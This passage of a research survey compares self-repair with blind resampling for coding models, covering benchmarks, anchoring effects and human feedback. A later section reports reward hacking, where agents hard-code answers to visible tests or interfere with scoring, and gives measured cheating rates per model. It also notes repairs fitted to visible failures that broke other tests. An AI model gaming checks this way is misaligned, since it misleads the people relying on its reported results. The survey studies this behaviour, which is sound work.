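Verma ran the most direct test of whether the feedback or the extra attempt does the work. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 family of open-weight coding models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were the 378 problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Each model made one first attempt per task and then up to eight retries on each failure, under four conditions:

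- blind resampling;
- the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect;
- the failed program and the real test output, with a failing input, the expected value and the value the program returned;
- the same test output with an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

The second condition works like a placebo in a drug trial because it resembles feedback but contains no diagnostic information. Subtracting its score from the third condition's score isolates the value of the test output. The difference between the first two conditions isolates the effect of seeing the failed program.

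| Percentage of tasks solved | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Blind resampling | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Test output and diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The smallest model solved 214 tasks on its first attempt, 260 after retries with test output, and 283 with blind resampling. Retrying with test output therefore scored 6.1 points lower than blind resampling, even though its repair gap, measured against the first attempt, is 12.2 points. The two figures differ only in their baseline, since both use the same model, tasks and repaired programs.

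The test output had little effect. Adding it to the bare notice did not change the smallest model's score and raised the middle model's by 2.6 points and the largest model's by 0.8, but Verma could not distinguish any of these results from chance. The loss came from showing the model its failed program, which lowered the score by 6.1 points for the smallest model and 6.9 for the middle one. At 7 billion parameters, the four conditions scored about the same.

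Blind resampling also used the fewest tokens at every model size. The smallest model generated 63,000 tokens with blind resampling, 129,000 when it was given test output, and 345,000 when it had to diagnose each failure. Unlike in Arimbur's comparison, all four methods stopped once a solution passed, so resampling saved tokens partly by succeeding sooner.

### Anchoring

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to an earlier attempt when it appears in the prompt. A model that sees the faulty `count_odds` loop, for example, will probably keep the loop and change a detail, while a fresh attempt might produce the one-line formula. Keeping the loop is fine there because one small edit fixes it. If the first program had used a method that could never work, every retry that adjusted it would be wasted.

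To look for anchoring, Verma measured how similar each attempt was to the one before, on a scale from 0 to 1. Showing the model its failed program raised the average similarity by 0.30 to 0.38. Between 33 and 68 per cent of those retries were nearly identical to the previous program, compared with 2 to 14 per cent under blind resampling. A successful one-character repair would also count as nearly identical, so similarity alone doesn't show harm. The case for anchoring depends on a correlation between similarity and failure.

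Several checks support this explanation. To test whether long prompts distract small models, Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the original prompts and found no measurable effect on the score. Asking for a diagnosis reduced the similarity, and at every model size it was best or tied for best among the three conditions in which a model saw its own code. The loss persisted when Verma ran the smallest model at full numerical precision instead of in compressed form. It also appeared in DeepSeek-Coder, a separate model family, where the failed program and notice lowered the score by 13.8 points for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and by 4.5 points for a 6.7-billion-parameter model.

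Across all six configurations, those with higher first-attempt scores had smaller losses (the correlation was 0.96). Verma's explanation is that stronger models write better first programs, so being anchored to one does less damage. Some of the correlation is arithmetic, because a model that fails fewer tasks has fewer on which resampling can do better. As a share of the tasks each model first failed, the loss is between 14 and 18 per cent for the four configurations with up to 3 billion parameters, 11 per cent for the larger DeepSeek model and 6 per cent for the largest Qwen. The trend towards smaller losses remains on this measure, but it depends on the last two models.

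*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) reports a similar result on harder cases. It tested models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 model-task pairs for which eight earlier programs had all failed. A pair counted as solved if a new program passed both the visible tests and tests that never appeared in the prompt. With equal numbers of new programs, blind resampling solved 26 of the 290 pairs, while showing the failed code solved 8. Adding facts from running that code raised the total to 26.

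İşcan and Verma disagree about whether the content of feedback matters. In İşcan's experiment, real facts did better than generic statements in the same format by 15 cases, whereas Verma found no measurable benefit from test output. İşcan's finding is fragile because the effect reversed in a small separate sample. Neither experiment showed that feedback beats blind resampling. In İşcan's, the facts only offset the harm done by the failed code.

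Anchoring can also occur when a model rewrites only part of a program. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) describes a method that uses test results to find the most suspicious stretch of code, removes it and has the model fill the gap. In 48.9 per cent of attempts, the model wrote the same code again, character for character. The model had generated that code in the first place, and the surrounding lines still made it a likely choice. With 16 attempts per task, this method solved 12 tasks that had been failing, while blind resampling solved 49. According to the paper, repetition alone does not account for the poor result.

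### Newer models and larger projects

A function of a few lines takes little work to write again. In a large project, starting over also discards what the model learned about the code, so the balance between repair and a fresh start could be different there. The closest test on models from 2026 is by Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*. They gave GPT-5.4 mini 75 real bugs from Python projects and had it attempt each one six times. The model worked as an agent that could read files, edit them and run the tests, with a limit of eight responses per attempt. It failed 181 of 449 attempts.

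Ye and colleagues restored the original code after each failure and had the model try again under five conditions. A plain retry with the same prompt fixed 29.8 per cent of the failures. Retries fixed 39.2 per cent when the prompt included a shortened transcript of the failed attempt, 37.2 per cent with a lesson that the model wrote from that transcript, 35.4 per cent with an automatic digest of the test failures, and 39.8 per cent with both the lesson and the digest. None of the differences from a plain retry was statistically significant.

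Across the whole benchmark, the model scored about 60 per cent on its first attempt. A plain retry would add 12.0 points and a retry with the transcript would add 15.8, so roughly three quarters of the larger gain comes from trying again. The stronger GPT-5.4 failed only 85 of 450 attempts, and its gains would be 8.2 and 10.2 points respectively. The plain retry also includes some self-repair, because the agent can run the tests as it works.

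The transcript may have raised the success rate, though mostly by making the agent more likely to edit code at all. If anchoring did as much harm here as in small models, the rate should have fallen. GPT-5.4 mini ended 31 per cent of plain retries without editing any Python file, either because it declared the task finished or because it reached the response limit. With the transcript, that happened in 14 per cent. Among retries that edited a file changed in the official fix, the success rates were almost the same, at 44.3 and 46.4 per cent. Allowing more responses might therefore remove much of the transcript's advantage.

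Ye and colleagues ran a follow-up that told the agent only that it had failed, to test whether this notice was enough. It had no significant effect on either model. GPT-5.4 mini fixed 12.2 percentage points more of its failures with the transcript than with the notice, the only one of twelve planned comparisons to reach significance. Verma, by contrast, found that detailed feedback added nothing to a notice, although a transcript also records which files the agent opened and what it tried.

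Some successful repairs damaged other parts of the project. Ye and colleagues ran the projects' full test suites and found that 11 of the 71 successful retries with a transcript failed other tests that the official fix passes, compared with 3 of the 54 successful plain retries. Counting these retries as failures shrinks the transcript's advantage from 9.4 points to 5.0.

The study also shows how a small sample can mislead. After 46 of the 75 bugs, the transcript appeared to add 18.6 points, and the result looked significant. On the remaining 29, it did 5.9 points worse than a plain retry. Ye and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a 7-point gain would take between 106 and 210 bugs on which the model fails at least once, and they had only 52.

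Another way to avoid repeating work is to keep the agent's investigation and discard its faulty edit. *PAUSE* (2026) rewinds a failed run to the last point before the agent changed any source code, then adds a plan written by another model. With plans by GPT-5.6 Sol, agents recovered 79 of 223 failures when they resumed from that point and 81 when they started again with the same plan. Starting again took twice as many model calls and 22 per cent more tokens, without clearly changing the number of successes. Agents that resumed from the same point without a plan recovered only 9. Rewinding also removes the faulty code, so the agent has less to anchor on.

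Trying again still helps recent models. Terminal-Bench lists GPT-5.5's results over five runs of each task. The model passed many tasks every time, but it built an interpreter for the MIPS processor in three of five runs and got the game Doom to run on that processor in one of five. By the pass@k formula, a second independent run would raise the estimated chance of at least one success from 60 to 90 per cent on the interpreter task and from 20 to 40 per cent on the Doom task.

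None of these studies compared self-repair with blind resampling for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The most recent models with that comparison are GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and their results are too imprecise to show whether self-repair works better.

### Why the results disagree

Model strength explains some of the disagreement. A stronger model can make better use of an error message, and its failed programs are more often worth keeping. The loss Verma found nearly vanished at 7 billion parameters, and Arimbur found a clear win for resampling only with the weakest of four models. In Olausson and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 gained from self-repair on APPS, while GPT-3.5 and Code Llama mostly did not. But stronger models also succeed more often when they start afresh, so repair won't necessarily win easily for the best models of late 2026, and the differences found for GPT-5.4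 are small and uncertain.

The studies also differed in temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies. At zero, the model always chooses the likeliest next token, so blind resampling is pointless because it returns the same program each time. Verma noticed this before the main experiment and used a temperature of 0.8 for every retry, as Olausson and colleagues did for all their programs. Arimbur used zero for repair and 0.8 for resampling. A repair loop can still make progress at zero, since each new program and error message changes the prompt, but if the model repeats its program, it receives the same error and may keep repeating it. Resampling at 0.8 produces more varied programs, but each one may be worse. Arimbur acknowledges that the comparison mixes the effect of feedback with that of temperature.

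Repair seems to help more on harder tasks. When a fresh program has a good chance of being correct, a few independent attempts will produce a correct one, so feedback can add little. GPT-3.5's best relative gains came on competition problems. The student models that Cupiał and colleagues tested on competitive programming also gained more from their own feedback than from unguided retries. İşcan's experiment is an exception. It used only tasks on which eight attempts had already failed, and repair still did no better than a fresh start. However, those models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and may have been too weak to use the information they were given.

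Feedback can also reveal the tests used for scoring. Arimbur, Verma, and Olausson and colleagues all took error messages from the scoring tests, which should help repair but not blind resampling. A narrow win for repair could therefore reflect knowledge of the tests more than skill at debugging. Verma's result is stronger because repair with feedback did worse despite this advantage. İşcan also required code to pass hidden tests. The side effects that Ye and colleagues found suggest that some agents had fitted their repairs to the failures they could see.

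### Leaderboards that allow a second attempt

At least one well-known coding leaderboard includes self-repair in its main score. Aider, a programming assistant, has a benchmark of 225 difficult exercises in six programming languages. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model that fails an exercise gets the test errors and a second attempt, with an instruction to fix the code and leave the tests alone. The main score is the pass rate after that second attempt.

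OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* announced that GPT-5, a 2025 model, had scored a record 88 per cent on Aider's benchmark. Under Aider's rules, that score includes exercises the model fixed on a second attempt, though it is easy to mistake for the share solved on the first. Steel, a website that republishes the leaderboard, labels the figure `pass_rate_2` and describes it as the share of exercises solved after the second attempt. The other measure it highlights is how often the model used the correct format for its edits.

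The two-attempt format suits the benchmark's purpose, which is to test whether a model can edit files and correct its mistakes as it would for someone using Aider. The ranking is also fair in that all models follow the same procedure. But two models could both score 88 per cent with very different first-attempt scores. Even publishing the first-attempt and final scores together would not show what caused the improvement, because the second attempt comes with output from the scoring tests, and Aider's procedure has no control in which a model that failed gets only the original exercise again.

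## Coding agents that correct themselves before submitting

Aider's benchmark can report separate results for a first and second attempt because its software runs the tests between them. A coding agent runs code itself, so it may go through several failed versions before the evaluator sees anything.

### Inside one run

Suppose a user of a shop's sales software complains that the monthly report leaves out orders from the last day of the month. An agent might proceed like this:

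1. It searches the project and finds the condition that selects the orders, `order.time < end`, where `end` is midnight at the start of the last day.
2. It changes `<` to `<=` and writes a short script that adds an order at 3 p.m. on 31 January. The order is still missing from the report, because 3 p.m. comes after midnight.
3. It restores the `<` and moves `end` to the first day of the next month by adding 1 to the month number. The January order appears.
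4. It runs the project's existing tests. The December test stops with `ValueError: month must be in 1..12`, because the code asked for month 13.
5. It adds a rule for December, runs everything again, sees no failures and submits.

The evaluator runs the scoring tests on the final version and records a pass on the first submission. But the agent wrote three versions, and two of them were wrong. If the same model had been asked for a single patch and couldn't run it, it might have stopped at `<=` and failed.

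Because an agent can correct its code before submitting, its pass@1 is the chance that the code it submits is right, rather than its first draft.

The difference also changes the repair gap. A model's first drafts might be right on 60 of 100 tasks, crash on 25 and give wrong results without crashing on 15. If the evaluator grades those drafts, the first-attempt score is 60 per cent. One round of repair with output from the scoring tests might then fix 20 of the crashes and 5 of the wrong results, raising the score to 85 per cent, for a repair gap of 25 points. As an agent, the same model could fix the 20 crashes during its run and score 80 per cent on its first submission. The evaluator's round of repair would then raise the score to the same 85 per cent, but the repair gap would be only 5 points.

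An evaluator could try to recover the first draft's score by saving and testing the code after every edit. But agents often spread one change over several edits, so an early version may fail only because it is unfinished.

### Training on test results

In an early study of self-debugging by Chen, Lin and colleagues, the evaluator had to build the repair loop. Developers have since trained models to test and revise code as part of their normal behaviour.

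One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect faulty programs with their error messages and corrections, and train the model to produce the corrections. Another is reinforcement learning on execution results. The model attempts a task, software tests the result, and training makes the actions in successful runs more likely. If the reward depends only on the final code, a run in which the model broke something, read the error and fixed it gets the same reward as a run with no mistakes. Training can therefore strengthen the model's tendency to check and revise its code without anyone writing a repair prompt. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related 2025 method, SWE-RL, which trains agents on the recorded history of software projects.

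In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested each model in its developer's own scaffold because, they write, developers train their leading models for those scaffolds. An unfamiliar scaffold might weaken an agent's self-repair as well as its first drafts. Neither paper measures how much of an agent's self-repair comes from training.

### Do agents notice their mistakes?

Many mistakes produce no error message, which makes them harder to notice. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, describe a customer-support task from late 2025 in which the agent had to look up graphics cards by the brand "Vortex Labs". The database spelled the name without a space, so the search returned nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models told the customer that the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious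 and searched by product name instead. Ritchie and colleagues saw this kind of recovery consistently in the stronger models and not in the weaker ones, but they don't give a rate, and the tasks did not involve programming.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects, including games, architectural designs and data analysis. They traced many failures to agents that could not check and fix their work, especially when checking meant looking at images or using an interactive product. About 18 per cent of the agents' deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, and 36 per cent were incomplete. Opening the files would have revealed many of these faults. The best of these 2025 agents completed only 2.5 per cent of the projects to a professional standard.

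Neither study counts the errors that agents made and caught before submitting. Final scores can't show this number, because a run in which the agent fixed ten errors gets the same score as a run with none.

### Faults that no given test reveals

VIBEPASS measures detection more directly by giving models programs with known faults. Bansal and colleagues took difficult problems from LiveCodeBench and collected 2,184 solutions from people and AI models. They discarded programs that crashed and kept AI-written ones that passed between 10 and 90 per cent of the official tests. This left 173 faulty programs for 76 problems. Their median pass rate was 71 per cent, according to Salesforce's blog post about the paper.

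The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the model judges whether a program is correct. In the second, it writes a test that exposes the fault, giving a permitted input on which the program fails and the correct answer for that input. For example, the faulty `count_odds` function handles the permitted input n = 4 correctly, but a test with n = 5 and an expected answer of 3 exposes the error. In the third, the model rewrites the program so that it passes all the official tests.

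The table gives percentages for six of the twelve models. The averages cover all twelve, except for repair, which did not include Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Solved the problem from scratch | Recognised the fault | Exposed it after being told it existed | Recognised and exposed it | Repaired it without a test | Repaired it after writing a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 82.7 | 79.8 | 75.1 | 59.0 | 55.0 |
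| GPT-5.2 | 71.1 | 83.8 | 68.2 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 80.3 | 68.8 | 48.0 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.9 | 75.1 | 63.0 | 59.0 | 70.5 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.4 | 62.4 | 60.7 | 45.7 | 35.0 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 39.9 | 26.0 | 15.6 | 29.0 | 15.5 |
| Average | 63.1 | 71.4 | 61.3 | 49.9 | 47.6 | 41.6 |

The models recognised 71.4 per cent of the faults on average. This figure probably overstates their ability, because the percentages are consistent with a test of only the 173 faulty programs, and a model that called every program faulty would have scored 100 per cent on such a test. Cuadron and Gupta used equal numbers of right and wrong changes, and their reviewers did little better than chance.

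The hardest part of writing a test was choosing an input that exposed the fault. When told that a fault existed, the models wrote a permitted input 86.4 per cent of the time, but one that exposed the fault only 63.8 per cent of the time. Once they had such an input, they almost always gave the right answer for it. Models that were better at programming were not always better at finding faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved far more problems from scratch than Claude Opus 4.6 but recognised and exposed far fewer faults.

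Having a test didn't raise the overall repair rate, which is surprising because a failing test is normally the first thing a programmer wants. Models that knew only that the program was faulty repaired it 47.6 per cent of the time. The rate was 45.9 per cent when they also received a test from the earlier task, and 41.6 per cent when they had to write a new test first. (The repair rates can't all come from exactly 173 programs, so comparisons with the other columns are rough.) Some of these tests missed the fault and probably sent the model after the wrong problem. But even when both tests were good, models succeeded 64.2 per cent of the time with a newly written test, 57.8 per cent with the earlier one and 63.9 per cent with none.

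The eleven models did no better when they started from a nearly correct program. Averaged over problems, they repaired 58.6 per cent without a test and solved 60.4 per cent from scratch. This is consistent with the mixed results of matched-budget comparisons.

VIBEPASS tests reasoning, however, and a coding agent can also run code. It could write a slow but simple solution, run it and the program being checked on thousands of small inputs, and look for differences in output. This is easier than reasoning out which input would expose a bug. The scores therefore probably understate what agents with a scaffold can detect. They also predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

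### Mistakes carried into the next stage

In a longer project, the agent has to build on code that contains the mistakes it missed. SlopCodeBench measures the effects across 36 projects with three to eight stages each, 196 stages in all. At every stage, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests or their results.

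In one project, the agent first builds a tool for searching Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. If the agent designs the whole program only for Python at the start, it has to rewrite much of it at the second and fifth stages.

Orlanski and colleagues score each stage three ways. The strict score requires the code to pass every test, including those from earlier stages. The isolated score leaves out the earlier tests. The core score counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score of the 15 models, at 14.8 per cent of stages. Its isolated score was 28.1 per cent and its core score was 66.8 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly higher core score, at 67.3 per cent, but its strict score was only 9.7 per cent. No model passed every test in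 a whole project.

GPT-5.5's strict and isolated scores differ by 26 stages. In those stages, its code met all the new requirements but failed at least one old test, because an earlier mistake remained or because the new work broke something.

Uncorrected mistakes add up quickly. If an agent gets each stage right 80 per cent of the time and never fixes an earlier error, its code has a 33 per cent (0.8⁵) chance of being fully correct after five stages. In Orlanski and colleagues' SlopCodeBench, the pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6 per cent at the first stage to 35.5 per cent at the last, while the average cost of a stage more than doubled. Some of that fall may come from harder requirements. The benchmark never replaces the agent's code with a correct version, so its results can't separate the effect of harder requirements from that of earlier mistakes.

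The agents also tended to add new features to functions that were already complicated. On one project, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. In 77 per cent of runs, complexity became more concentrated, which can make later faults harder to find and fix. Asking for cleaner code improved style but not correctness. It cut the share of redundant code in GPT-5.5's programs by about a third, while the strict score dropped from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent.

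The newest models in these results are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't show whether the best agents of late 2026 handle long projects better.

### Limits on tokens and submissions

Self-repair uses part of an agent's budget. If the evaluator caps tokens, the runs most likely to hit the cap are those in which the agent is still debugging. A low cap can therefore make an agent fail a task it would have solved with more tokens. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, which had a limit of eight responses, some retries ended before the agent had edited any code.

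Later steps in a long run also require more processing, because the model usually rereads the conversation each time it acts. If each cycle of editing and testing adds 5,000 tokens, and the model rereads all of them every cycle, it processes 275,000 tokens over ten cycles and 1,050,000 over twenty, nearly four times as many.

The number of permitted submissions also matters because a rejection gives the agent a result from the scoring tests. Before submitting, the agent has only its own checks and any visible tests. If an agent scores 60 per cent on its first submission and repairs 30 per cent of its failures after being told only that it failed, as GPT-5.6 did in Cuadron and Gupta's study, a second submission would raise its score to 72 per cent. The agent may have made just as many edits before its first submission, but those edits did not draw on the scoring tests.

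*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports Remote Labor Index results for agents that revise their work before submitting it. A second AI agent checks each deliverable against the brief, as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises until the reviewer accepts the work or the budget runs out. Human evaluators then compare only the final version with a professional's work. With this process, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent of projects to a professional standard, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent.

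Each project could take up to 24 hours and cost up to 50 dollars for most models, or 150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The Center set these budgets so that few projects would reach them. The Center found that the critic improved results but does not say by how much. The rise from 2.5 per cent in 2025 therefore reflects better models as well as new tools, larger budgets and more revision. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at high effort. That score is directly comparable with Fable 5's only if both models had the same critic and an equivalent budget.

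An AI reviewer can miss what a client would notice. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A reviewer that looked only at the picture would have had no reason to ask for another revision.

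### When the visible test becomes the goal

A repair loop that ends when a visible test passes accepts any change that makes the test pass. If the test checks only that `count_odds(5)` returns 3, a program that always returns 3 will end the loop just as a correct one would. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as meeting a task's checks while violating its intent. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this behavior if the tests that determine the reward have the same weakness.

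The rules an evaluator announces may encourage agents to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's submission.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. All the rates in the table come from the tracker, some directly and some through Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

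| Model | Runs with cheating, % |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The smaller differences may be due to chance, since Faisal's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The scenarios also cover more than repair loops, so a coding score can't be corrected by subtracting these rates. Still, the rates suggest that extra rounds of repair against a visible test would inflate some models' scores much more than others'. Hidden tests with new inputs would catch a program that works only for n = 5, but not an agent that interfered with the scoring itself.

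## What human feedback adds and how much work it leaves

Tests check only what somebody thought to test. A person who reads the code can also explain why it fails, notice that it solves the wrong problem, or reject it because it would be hard to maintain. Researchers have measured how much this feedback raises a model's success rate and how much work remains for a person after the code passes its tests.

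### Explanations from real people

The most careful comparison of human and AI explanations dates from 2023 and is now out of date. Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests. Two programmers explained each program, and GPT-4 also wrote two explanations for each. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from every explanation, for a total of 2,000 from the human explanations and 2,000 from its own. The table shows the percentage of each set that passed the tests.

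| Difficulty of the problem | GPT-4's explanation | A person's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| Interview | 19.3 | 45.7 |
| Competition | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| All | 33.3 | 52.6 |

Human explanations quadrupled the success rate on competition problems, though from a very low level. The percentages are consistent with a split of 28 introductory, 6 interview and 6 competition programs, so the interview and competition comparisons rest on very little data.

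The people may have told GPT-4 the answer. Olausson and colleagues read all the explanations to check, and found that only 2 of the 80 human ones contained pseudocode or Python beyond an occasional single line, so GPT-4 rarely had a block of code to copy. But a one-line suggestion can be the whole fix, as "the range should end at n + 1" is for the `count_odds` problem, and 42 of the human explanations suggested a specific small change.

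GPT-4 suggested small changes even more often, in 54 of its 80 explanations, so specific advice alone can't explain the difference. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the human ones, which could explain nearly all of the difference. If none of the inaccurate explanations led to a successful repair, the others succeeded about 56 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 58 per cent for people.

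Olausson and colleagues also say that people are better at suggesting large changes, such as a different algorithm, but the evidence for this is thin. Among explanations that seemed correct, 29 per cent of the human ones and 27 per cent of GPT-4's proposed a large change. People sometimes admitted they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

The participants, then, mainly supplied correct diagnoses, which let GPT-4 fix many faults that it had misdiagnosed. The experiment doesn't show how human feedback compares with blind resampling, because every repair started from an explanation. Olausson and colleagues also didn't record how long the participants spent on each program, so the amount of human time behind the extra successes is unknown.

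A later study with real people points the same way. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELABORATION*, divided human help with competitive programming into four stages:

- comprehension, where a person clarifies the requirements, such as what to do with an empty input;
- planning, where the person suggests an algorithm and may even provide pseudocode;
- coding, where the person advises on details such as which data structure to use;
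- debugging, where the person identifies errors.

Five computer science graduate students helped GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, debug its programs for 300 problems that it could not have seen in training. The students could describe errors but not edit the code, and the exchange lasted up to ten rounds. Before they helped, GPT-4 Turbo had revised its programs using compiler messages and comments from another model, o1-mini, which raised the share of problems solved from 33 to 38 per cent. The students' help raised it to 62 per cent overall, and from 8 to 29 per cent on the hardest problems.

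Much of the students' advantage again seems to have come from accuracy. Of the errors the students reported, 81 per cent were real, compared with 23 per cent of those reported by automatic debugging. The students also found 71 per cent of the errors in the programs, while automatic debugging found 40 per cent. When GPT-4 Turbo was given an accurate report, it fixed the error in 87 per cent of cases if the report came from the students and 75 per cent if it came from automatic debugging.

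Some of the 24-point gain may have come from the extra rounds, since the experiment had no group in which the model kept trying without help. The students may also have used the clarifications, suitable algorithms and correct solutions that Yang and colleagues added to the problems, partly as a reference for human helpers.

For somewhat newer models, the best evidence comes from paid work. In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents 322 simple jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Experienced freelancers had broken each job into 5 to 20 criteria. They marked the agent's work against each criterion and added comments, and the agent could then try again.

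| Percentage of jobs completed | First attempt | After one round of human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5 | 19.6 | 33.5 |

These repair gaps of 11 to 14 points cover all kinds of work, from translation to engineering. In software development alone, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 68 to 84 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58 to 74, and GPT-5 from 53 to 63. Those percentages are consistent with a total of 19 jobs, in which case each model would have gained only two or three.

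The freelancers' comments resembled output from scoring tests because they followed the same criteria that decided the score. The agents had these criteria from the start, so they mostly learned from the comments which ones they had failed to meet and why. Yi and colleagues did not have agents retry without comments, so part of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

### Simulated users

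People are slow and expensive, so most interactive benchmarks use a language model to simulate the user. The simulated user often has access to information that a real user would not have, including the correct solution.

Yang and colleagues' benchmark shows how much the helper's knowledge matters. They had o1-mini play both a "student", which relied on its own knowledge, and a "teacher", which could also see the annotations and correct solutions. On problems the models had not seen in training, the average score rose from 23.3 per cent without help to 26.4 per cent with the student and 32.6 per cent with the teacher. Help at the coding stage raised scores most, and help with debugging added little.

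But the teacher, o1-mini, solved 59.3 per cent of these problems by itself, while the best score any other model reached with its help was GPT-4o's 48.8 per cent. These gains are therefore weak evidence of hidden capability in the weaker models, since so much of the ability came from the teacher.

A simulated user can also restore information that the evaluator removed. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to shorten each problem description to one sentence, which left out details that a solution needed. The same model then played a user who knew the full description and a correct solution but was told not to reveal the solution. Ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, had up to five rounds to revise their programs. The table gives the average percentage of tests passed on three sets of problems.

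| | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description, one attempt | 33.5 | 69.9 | 71.4 |
| Short description, model criticises itself | 3.4 | 27.4 | 48.3 |
| Short description, user rephrases the task | 28.9 | 18.3 | 69.3 |
| Short description, one sentence of feedback | 27.1 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Short description, a paragraph of feedback | 38.1 | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| Short description, suggested changes to the code | 42.8 | 63.1 | 75.9 |

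A paragraph of feedback adds between 20 and 38 points compared with self-criticism. It adds 5 points on APPS compared with a single attempt given the full description, but loses about 4 on each of the other two benchmarks. Most of the apparent benefit came from recovering the missing details.

The order of the ten models often changed when they received feedback, and on LiveCodeBench some moved by four places. The strongest models mostly stayed near the top. A ranking based on first attempts may therefore be a poor guide to which middling model works best with a person. But chance could explain some of the movement, because the LiveCodeBench results came from only 70 problems.

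Two benchmarks from June 2026 test newer agents on larger projects. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 109 tasks from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. A simulated user stands in for the original developer and, after each of the agent's turns, either stays silent or sends a message, for instance to correct a mistake or add a requirement.

Wu and colleagues measure how much correction each agent needs, counting an explicit correction as 1 and a hint as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63 per cent of runs and needed an average of 1.38 corrections per task. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 58 per cent and needed 1.59. MiniMax-2.7, the weakest of the seven models, succeeded in 40 per cent and needed 2.17.

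Across the seven models, those that needed less correction scored higher (correlation −0.92). This is partly built into the measure, because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct. The correction count is still useful, since two agents with the same score after correction can take up very different amounts of a person's time and attention. The count doesn't show how much the corrections helped, because all the agents received them.

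The other benchmark, *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), shows that working with a user can make a task harder. It started with 75 tasks that had complete descriptions. In the interactive version, a simulated user began with a vague request, inspected the agent's work and revealed the requirements one at a time. The success rate of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 50.7 to 26.7 per cent, and that of GPT-5.5 from 48.0 to 24.7 per cent. The cost per task more than doubled for Opus 4.8 and more than tripled for GPT-5.5.

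The agents usually had all the requirements by the end, but they had to fit them into code they had already written. When Raghavendra and colleagues classified the failures, about a third of the labels were for forgotten requirements and another third for technical mistakes. A further 12 per cent were for cases where the simulated user never mentioned something the tests required, which was a fault in the benchmark. The result is consistent with the gains from human explanations, because Olausson's participants gave GPT-4 something it lacked, while this simulated user withheld information the agent would otherwise have had from the start.

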